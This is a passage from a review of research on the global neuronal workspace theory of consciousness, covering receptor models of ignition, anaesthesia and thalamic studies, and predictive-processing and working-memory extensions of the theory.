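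Klatzmann and colleagues then varied the receptors and the types of target neuron. With some combinations, activity died out everywhere, and with others it persisted across the whole cortex, including V1. Persistent activity was confined to association areas only if feedforward connections excited other excitatory neurons, mainly through AMPA receptors, while feedback connections relied more on NMDA receptors and also reached inhibitory neurons.

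The mix of receptors at connections within each area also mattered. Prefrontal and parietal neurons fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes per second when NMDA receptors supplied 20% of the local excitation, and at about 40 when they supplied 80%. When NMDA receptors supplied all of it, the area could no longer hold two stable states.

The model predicts that the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors should be higher in sensory areas than in association areas, because sensory areas receive a lot of NMDA-based feedback. Measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex are consistent with this. Neurons higher in the hierarchy have more of both receptors, but AMPA receptors increase faster, so the NMDA share falls (r = −0.81 with position in the hierarchy). In the two versions of the model that failed to ignite realistically, the NMDA share rose along the hierarchy instead.

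That is a good match, but the prediction was not blind, because the macaque measurements had appeared in 2023 and studies of human brains had already found the same gradient. The measurements also give only the total number of receptors in a region, not which connections use them. The model depends most on the separate NMDA shares for feedforward, feedback and local connections, which Klatzmann and colleagues acknowledge nobody has measured.

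The older assumption therefore holds only as a matter of degree. Feedback connections use relatively more NMDA than feedforward connections do, but both receptors contribute, and the NMDA receptors that sustain activity are mostly within the association areas. In this model, feedback on balance slightly inhibits the sensory areas, whereas in the 2005 simulation it amplified them. The late activity of the sensory areas is also not all-or-none.

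### The vigilance signal

Neuromodulators such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline change how readily large groups of neurons respond. The 2005 simulation represents them with a single current, the ascending vigilance signal, so it cannot distinguish their individual effects. Dehaene and Changeux found that when this signal crosses a precise threshold, the network begins to produce gamma oscillations without any stimulus.

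Dehaene, in *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux* (a 2026 lecture), identifies this threshold as a Hopf bifurcation, the point at which a steady state becomes unstable and gives way to an oscillation. In the simplest textbook case, the amplitude A of the oscillation follows

dA/dt = μA − A³

where μ measures how far the controlling signal is above the threshold. If μ is negative, any oscillation dies away. If μ is positive, the oscillation grows until A equals √μ. It therefore reaches an amplitude of 0.1 when μ is 0.01, and 0.2 when μ is 0.04. In this case the oscillation begins at a definite point but grows gradually from nothing, whereas an igniting network jumps from one state to another. That would suit the level of consciousness, which also seems to vary almost continuously.

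When the vigilance signal is strong, the network produces one spontaneous ignition after another, which Dehaene compares to William James's stream of consciousness. These ignitions can block outside stimuli, so more vigilance does not always improve perception. But according to *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a short summary that *PLoS Biology* published with the original paper, spontaneous activity sometimes helps the brain process outside stimuli.

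In 2011, Dehaene and Changeux added little to this account. They mentioned the vigilance signal only briefly, and their discussion of anaesthesia focused on the cortex. They cited recordings by Velly and colleagues (2007) from patients with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex. As the patients lost consciousness under sevoflurane or propofol, the complexity of the cortical signal dropped abruptly, but the signal from below the cortex barely changed for several minutes. Dehaene and Changeux concluded that the drugs disrupt the cortex first, and that the thalamus changes later as a result.

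### What anaesthesia can show

General anaesthetics act on very different molecules. Propofol strengthens inhibition through GABA receptors. Sevoflurane does too, but it also has many other effects, while ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors. If they all disrupt the workspace, that would suggest a common cause of unconsciousness.

Mashour and colleagues cite human brain scans in which three anaesthetics disconnect the prefrontal cortex from the posterior parietal cortex. Several studies also suggest that anaesthetics weaken feedback from frontal areas more than feedforward signals.

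Barttfeld and colleagues (2015) found that in awake monkeys, the pattern of correlated activity between brain areas changed from moment to moment and was far more varied than the anatomical wiring would suggest. Under anaesthesia, there were fewer patterns, and they stayed close to the wiring. Uhrig and colleagues (2018) found this effect with propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine, and Demertzi and colleagues (2019) found a similar loss of variety in patients in vegetative or minimally conscious states. These findings fit the simulation, in which a conscious network at rest moves through many different states.

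Ketamine and propofol have similar effects on the network but act through different receptors, so losing consciousness under anaesthesia cannot depend specifically on blocking NMDA receptors.

Waking an animal while it is still receiving an anaesthetic is a more demanding test. Pal and colleagues (2018) did this in rats under sevoflurane by manipulating acetylcholine signalling in the medial prefrontal cortex. The same treatment did not wake the rats when applied to two parts of the posterior parietal cortex. Mashour and colleagues see this as evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps control the level of consciousness.

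But Pal and colleagues (2020) found that waking rats in this way did not restore the connectivity measured by EEG. Mashour and colleagues suggest that the site of stimulation or the recording method may explain this. They may be right, but the result is still a problem for their case, much of which rests on loss of connectivity. If rats can wake without that connectivity returning, the measure is either too crude or not closely tied to wakefulness. The prefrontal cortex might also have woken the rats by activating arousal centres deeper in the brain, in which case their waking would be little evidence for or against a workspace.

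Results from stimulating the thalamus fit the theory better. Donoghue and colleagues (2019) and Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) reversed anaesthesia in monkeys by electrically stimulating the central thalamus, and connectivity between cortical areas also returned. Schiff and colleagues (2007) had earlier reported a slow, lasting improvement in a minimally conscious patient after similar stimulation. Almost all sedative drugs depress the thalamus, but ketamine does not, so thalamic depression cannot be the common cause of anaesthesia either.

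All these experiments change the level of consciousness, but GNW theory is mainly about its content. A signal can be necessary for being awake without helping to select what a person experiences. Mashour and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they criticise Baars.

Anaesthetics tend to spare the brain's early responses to a stimulus and suppress the late ones, as we would expect if the drugs prevent ignition. Warnaby and colleagues (2016) found that after people given propofol stopped responding, the insula, a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, became disconnected from prefrontal and parietal areas, but some brain responses to stimuli persisted. Mashour and colleagues suggest that the cortex may still have represented those stimuli but could not broadcast them.

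Lamme could accept most of this, because anaesthetics also suppress feedback within the sensory areas, which on his view would be enough to remove the experience. The other rival theories can accommodate the loss of feedback too. Some people also report dreams after routine surgery, so failing to respond under anaesthesia does not prove that experience has stopped. The anaesthesia studies make it plausible that the workspace breaks down when people lose consciousness, but they do little to show that GNW theory is better than its rivals.

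### The thalamus and the content of perception

More recent work suggests that the thalamus affects the content of consciousness as well as its level. This work began with Takahashi and colleagues, who trained mice to report a small movement of a whisker. When a mouse reported a movement, correctly or not, large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex fired in bursts. Stimulating these neurons' apical dendrites, the upper branches that extend towards the cortical surface, increased both hits and false alarms, which in signal detection terms resembles a raised baseline more than better transmission. Inhibiting either the dendrites or a nearby part of the thalamus made movements harder to detect.

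Whyte, Müller and colleagues built a model to explain this in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025). In the model, a layer 5 neuron bursts when activity in its cell body reaches the apical dendrites and triggers a long-lasting calcium signal there. Input from the thalamus makes activity more likely to pass between the cell body and the dendrites. Inhibiting the dendrites makes the calcium signal harder to trigger, while inhibiting the thalamus mainly weakens the link between the dendrites and the cell body. Either change leaves fewer neurons bursting and raises the threshold for detection.

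With the same settings, the model also simulated binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between them. The image perceived first was the one whose neurons first formed a loop with the thalamus. Those neurons could then burst, stay active and silence the neurons for the other image. In the model, the thalamus thus helps determine which image a person sees while their level of wakefulness stays constant.

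The idea is compatible with GNW theory, because Mashour and colleagues already accepted in 2020 that loops through the thalamus help to sustain activity, and that conscious access is therefore not purely cortical. But the model by Whyte and colleagues has no prefrontal cortex and no broadcast, and they count a touch as perceived if the number of spikes would allow an ideal observer to detect it. The model therefore fits Lamme's theory at least as well as GNW theory.

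### Why a sleeping pill can sometimes restore awareness

Zolpidem is a sleeping pill that strengthens inhibition through GABA receptors, yet 5% to 7% of patients with disorders of consciousness improve when they take it. Achilli and colleagues, including Changeux, tried to explain this with a simulated workspace of 144 neurons, 116 excitatory and 28 inhibitory. The network received a digit from 0 to 3 and, after a short delay, had to respond if the digit was even, with a score of 0.5 representing chance performance.

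They then disabled some of the neurons and let the network recover. With a scattered 86% of the inhibitory neurons disabled, the network scored 0.59. Making the remaining inhibitory connections 70% stronger raised the score to 0.73. Stronger inhibition didn't substantially help recovery when they had removed a moderate or large share of the excitatory neurons, and it generally worsened performance after small inhibitory lesions. They argue that groups of neurons need inhibition to compete, so that one group can win and hold on to the digit. A drug that restores this competition can help even though it is a sedative.

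This would explain why so few patients respond, but the evidence is still weak. The improvement to 0.73 had a p-value of 0.015, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0045 the modellers set because they tested many doses. The excitatory neurons in the model also connect only to others in their own column, so the model lacks the long-range excitatory axons that define workspace neurons. Achilli and colleagues suggest testing the idea in patients, using PET scans of GABA receptors and EEG measures of the balance between excitation and inhibition to predict who will respond to the drug.

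## How do prediction and working memory fit into the workspace?

In the simulations of ignition, feedback from higher areas changes how strongly lower areas fire but carries no specific content. According to predictive processing, a broad family of theories about the brain, feedback carries predictions. The brain maintains a model of the world, which higher areas use to send predictions down to lower ones, while signals from the senses travel up. The difference between the predictions and the signals, called the prediction error, updates the model so that its next predictions fit the input better.

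How much the model should change depends on how reliable the prediction and the observation are. Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, measures reliability as precision, which is one divided by the variance. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the best new estimate is:

new estimate = prior + [π_obs / (π_prior + π_obs)] × (observation − prior)

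π_prior and π_obs are the two precisions. The last bracket is the prediction error, and the fraction before it determines how much that error changes the model. This is a general rule of Bayesian inference, and neither *Neuron* review states it.

As an invented example, suppose someone expects an object at position 0, with precision 4, and then sees it at position 10, with precision 1. The fraction is 1/5, so the new estimate is 2. If the two precisions were equal, the estimate would be 5.

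### From a missing ingredient to a predictive workspace

Dehaene and Changeux already had some of these ideas in 2011. They wrote that the first wave of activity reaches many possible interpretations of a stimulus at once, and that feedback then favours a single coherent one. They also compared conscious access to a decision that combines sensory evidence with prior knowledge. But they called a Bayesian perspective an "ingredient that still needs to be integrated".

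An experiment by Melloni and colleagues (2011) prompted that remark. Participants looked for a letter hidden in visual noise, first in a series of images in which it became clearer and then in the same series reversed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Expectations speed up conscious perception*, they took relatively long to recognise the letter the first time, but in the reversed series they could still see it at very poor resolution. *The latency of visual consciousness is variable* puts the brain signal correlated with recognition at about 300 milliseconds without prior knowledge and about 200 with it.

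That was awkward for the theory, which relied on the P3b to date conscious access. Dehaene and Changeux pointed out that in the reverse series people already held the letter in working memory, so perhaps little new information had to enter the workspace. The earlier signal is also hard to interpret, because it was larger when people missed the letter than when they saw it. *Cortical Neural Synchronization Underlies Primary Visual Consciousness of Qualia* tentatively suggests that it reflected a mismatch between the letter people expected and what they saw. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that knowledge helps people see the letter than that it makes them see it sooner.

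By 2020, Mashour and colleagues had included prediction in the theory. They propose that workspace neurons hold a compressed, symbolic model of some aspect of the world, and that broadcast carries this model's predictions to lower areas. Broadcast would then both share the selected information and give the specialised processors expectations to check against their own input.

The proposal takes up one paragraph, and Mashour and colleagues present it as something that "can be combined" with the workspace, not as part of its core. It leaves two large gaps. First, it allows sensory signals either to amplify the model's prediction or to measure its error. An expected stimulus should produce more activity if the signals amplify the prediction and less if they measure the error, so the theory can accommodate either result unless it specifies when each applies. Second, no equations connect inference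 with ignition, so it is unclear how high the model's confidence, or how large the error, must be before the workspace ignites.

Many researchers still treat workspace theory and predictive processing as separate theories. Mudrik (2025) describes a 2022 public debate at which Dehaene spoke for the workspace, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth had planned to present predictive processing as a theory of its own.

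### Surprise with and without consciousness

Mashour and colleagues draw one testable claim from the predictive reading. Some local predictions can continue without consciousness, but predictions that depend on the content of working memory require a conscious model. Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) had already devised a way to separate these two kinds of prediction in hearing.

Experimenters played sequences of five sounds. In the sequence XXXXY, four identical sounds precede a different one. The last sound breaks a local pattern, and the auditory areas respond with the mismatch negativity, even in patients who are in a coma or a vegetative state. After hearing XXXXY many times, however, listeners come to expect the change at the end. An occasional XXXXX then breaks the global pattern, even though its five sounds are identical. To notice this, a listener must have learned the rule across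 sequences.

Healthy listeners produced a P3b in response to the rare XXXXX, but patients in a coma and most patients in a vegetative state did not. The response could appear in minimally conscious patients and in those with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but paralysed. By 2020 there was also evidence that the local response persists during sleep and inattention, and that the global response comes from higher temporal and prefrontal regions.

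These results match the prediction, but detecting the global rule takes memory and attention as well as consciousness. A patient could hear every sound and still lose track of the pattern. The test also relies on the P3b, which can be missing even when people report seeing a stimulus, if it was irrelevant to their task. A global response is therefore fairly good evidence of consciousness, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. The few vegetative patients who respond may have been misdiagnosed. Dehaene and Changeux mention one patient, first classed as vegetative, who answered yes-or-no questions by controlling brain activity in a scanner.

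People's awareness of their own mistakes shows a similar division. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) asked participants to look away from a visual target. Their eyes often jumped towards it first, and participants did not notice many of these slips. About 80 milliseconds after an unnoticed slip, the middle of the frontal cortex still produced a strong signal, the error-related negativity. When participants noticed a slip, this signal was larger and a wave resembling the P3b followed it.

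Mashour and colleagues explain the early signal as a comparison between two routes. A fast, unconscious route links perception directly to action, while a slower, conscious one works out the intended response. If the two responses differ, the brain registers an error. This would explain why Charles and colleagues (2013) found the early signal after a wrong button press only if the person had consciously seen the stimulus. Someone who hadn't would have no conscious intention to compare with the action.

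The two findings are compatible, because the participants who did not notice their own eye movements could see the target. Together they suggest that the brain may need a conscious model to generate the prediction but can detect the error without the person knowing. Noticing the error seems to be a further step. In recordings from inside the human brain, Fu and colleagues (2019) found that the early signal did not predict whether people would slow down on the next trial, but later, sustained firing did.

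### A formal model of the predictive workspace

Whyte and Smith (2020), in *The Predictive Global Neuronal Workspace*, set out to supply the missing equations. They object that workspace theorists had dropped the P3b as a specific marker of access without revising the theory or offering new predictions, a pattern that the philosopher Imre Lakatos considered a symptom of a degenerating research programme. Their alternative builds on an earlier proposal, described in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, that ignition corresponds to the accumulation of evidence for one hypothesis about the world.

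The mathematics comes from active inference, a framework in which perception and action both serve to minimise surprise, meaning how improbable an observation is under the organism's model. Surprise is too hard to compute directly, so the organism minimises an upper bound on it, called variational free energy. It can do this through perception, by revising its beliefs, or through action, by gaining information or bringing about the observations it prefers.

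Whyte and Smith simulated a subject in the three-phase experiment by Pitts and colleagues, in which a pattern of bars briefly turns into a square while coloured discs surround it. Their model has two levels. The lower level represents the visual system and the production of single words, and it changes quickly, with each new image. The upper level represents the workspace and changes more slowly. It tracks which sequence of images the trial contains, how far the trial has progressed, and what to report. Beliefs at the lower level serve as observations for the upper level.

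To produce a sentence such as "I see a square", a system has to keep the square in memory while it selects each word in turn. Whyte and Smith therefore argue that conscious access can occur only at a level slow enough to integrate and coordinate the faster processes below it.

The model treats both attention and stimulus strength as precision. Raising either makes the image better evidence about what is there, much as a higher π_obs moves the estimate towards the observation. Whyte and Smith ran 100 trials in each of four conditions with the square present. On some measures the simulated subject had to choose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

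| Stimulus | Attention | Correct forced choices | Reported as seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Absent | 47% | 10% |
| Weak | Present | 61% | 36% |
| Strong | Absent | 58% | 11% |
| Strong | Present | 96% | 99% |

The pattern resembles the distinction between subliminal and preconscious stimuli. Whyte and Smith acknowledge that they adjusted the settings to produce it, but reply that there might have been no consistent settings that worked. The simulated subject reports a square only when it is sufficiently more confident in "square" than in "bars", but unseen squares still raised activity at the upper level. This result is more informative than the pattern, and it would explain why Salti and colleagues (2015) could decode the position of unseen targets from frontal and parietal cortex.

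The model also gives a new explanation of the late wave. Each belief has a variable v, which stands for the average voltage of a group of neurons. With two possible sequences, the firing rate for "square" is

firing rate = e^v_square / (e^v_square + e^v_bars)

and the simulated scalp signal is the rate at which v changes. The firing rate therefore represents how strong a belief is, and the scalp signal how fast it is changing. To take invented timings, a confidence of 95% requires v_square to exceed v_bars by about 2.9. If that gap opens in 50 milliseconds, the average signal is six times as large as if it opens in 300, although the final belief is the same.

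Whyte and Smith use this to account for the missing P3b in the experiment by Pitts and colleagues. They first set attention to the square very low and chose a stimulus strength at which the simulated subject reported it on 53% of trials. Raising attention slightly, to represent people who now knew about the square but did not need it, increased reports to 99% without producing a late wave, because confidence grew gradually. With full attention, reports reached 100% and a large late wave appeared.

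The explanation is elegant, and it shows how a result that was awkward for the theory can follow from it. But Whyte and Smith also chose the attention value for the middle phase, so the explanation is less independent of the data than it may look. In addition, the 53% is a share of simulated trials, whereas Pitts and colleagues found that half of their participants failed to notice the square.

The model also predicts that when people attend to a clear stimulus, the late wave will be smaller if they expect that stimulus and larger if they expect something else. This fits Melloni and colleagues' finding that prior exposure made people report more stimuli as seen and reduced the P3b. But that result was nine years old, and the experiment did not vary attention. Whyte and Smith propose an experiment that would combine three kinds of expectation with two levels of attention and two of stimulus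 strength. Correct expectations in the model also improve both visibility and forced choices, but Andersen and colleagues (2019) found that explicit cues improved only visibility.

A more serious difficulty is that Whyte and Smith's model changes what ignition means. In Klatzmann and colleagues' receptor-based model, an area settles into one of two stable states. In Whyte and Smith's, confidence can take intermediate values, and the simulated subject says "seen" once a report becomes the better option. The equations therefore connect inference with reporting and with the late wave, but they do not explain why brain activity divides sharply into two groups. A full combination of the theories would have to show how a gradual change in belief can trigger a bifurcation.

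Whyte, Hohwy and Smith later extended the approach to no-report experiments in *An active inference model of conscious access*. They argue that the selection of mental actions can reconcile the results with those from experiments in which people report what they see. *Active inference as a computational framework for consciousness* (2022) makes the more general criticism that such models need testing against new neural data and have yet to account for what experience is like. Supporters of competing theories are now working together on the broader question. Robinson and Corcoran's co-authors on *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) include Whyte, Karl Friston (the main developer of active inference) and the integrated information theorist Giulio Tononi.

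### Attention as the last filter

Mashour and colleagues still treat attention as a gateway to conscious access, but they add that attention includes many different filters. Most of these may work unconsciously, with only the last one controlling entry to the workspace. For example, a cue that people cannot see may still draw their attention to a location and improve their perception of what appears there.

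Some experiments seem to separate attention from consciousness completely, because brain recordings show different effects for each. Mashour and colleagues doubt that the separation is complete, because in some of these experiments participants attended to a location while the experimenters measured awareness of a pattern shown there. The participants were presumably aware of the location, and could not attend to the features of a pattern they had not seen.

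In the 2020 review, attention also helps assemble what enters the workspace. When a person attends to one feature of an object, the brain tends to select the object's other features as well, even if distant areas represent them. During a search for a particular shape, stronger firing spreads from neurons that represent the shape to neurons that represent its location. Mashour and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that this shared increase in firing binds the features together and brings the whole object into awareness. This would explain why people see coherent objects.

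### Memories that the brain keeps without firing

People can keep several things in mind, although the theory allows only one conscious content at a time. To reconcile the two, Mashour and colleagues propose that only the item in the focus of attention is conscious, and that persistent firing across many brain areas maintains it. Other items remain available through weaker firing in local processors or through activity-silent memory, in which temporary changes in synapses store the information. The brain can restore such an item by reactivating the neurons that encoded it, which also refreshes the synapses before the trace fades.

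The theory predicts that a silent memory can preserve something the brain has already worked out, but that the brain has to reactivate it before transforming it, for instance by mentally rotating it. Mashour and colleagues think silent storage should count only as short-term memory, because no mental work takes place in it.

Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, tested whether people can remember something they never saw. They masked a target and asked participants to report its location after a delay, while recording brain activity with MEG. Participants located targets better than chance even when they said they had not seen them. This was unexpected under the theory, because Dehaene and Changeux had put the usual limit of subliminal effects at about half a second in 2011, and these memories lasted several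 seconds. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) asked 38 participants to remember two flashed locations and their order for 2.5 seconds, and concluded that even the order can be remembered without awareness.

Another 2019 experiment by Trübutschek and colleagues tested the claim about transformation. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* describes the design. A barely visible square appeared on 80% of trials. After a delay, a cue told participants either to report where the square had been or to mentally rotate that position clockwise or anticlockwise. They did better than chance even when they had not seen the square. While they waited for the cue, the neural markers of conscious processing appeared only for seen squares, and trials with unseen squares looked the same as trials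 with no square. According to Mashour and colleagues, when participants had to transform the memory, a decodable pattern of activity returned, along with the usual signs of conscious access.

The main objection is that "unseen" depends on participants' own reports. *Working Memory and Consciousness* distinguishes two ways conscious memory could explain the 2017 result. Participants may have glimpsed some targets and wrongly rated them as unseen, or they may have guessed the location at once and consciously remembered the guess. Either way, brain activity on correct unseen trials should have resembled activity on seen trials, and Trübutschek and colleagues used this comparison to argue against both explanations. The comparison makes a conscious guess on every trial unlikely, but a faint glimpse on a minority of trials could produce above-chance answers while leaving too weak a signal for MEG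 to detect.

The same limitation applies to the word "silent". Mashour and colleagues note that neurons fire weakly for some unattended items, and that MEG and functional MRI may miss this activity. King and colleagues (2016) could decode some information about unseen targets throughout an 800-millisecond delay, so the memory may sometimes involve weak firing rather than none. It is also uncertain whether a brief, masked image can change synapses quickly enough. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* raises this doubt about rapidly presented stimuli in general.

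The rotation experiment is good evidence that transforming a memory requires renewed activity. It is harder to tell whether it also requires consciousness, because participants had rated the squares as unseen, and the evidence that the memory became conscious comes from brain signals. If researchers count those signals as proof of consciousness, they would classify any transformation that involved the signals as conscious, even if it wasn't. Asking participants what they were aware of during the rotation would be a more direct test.
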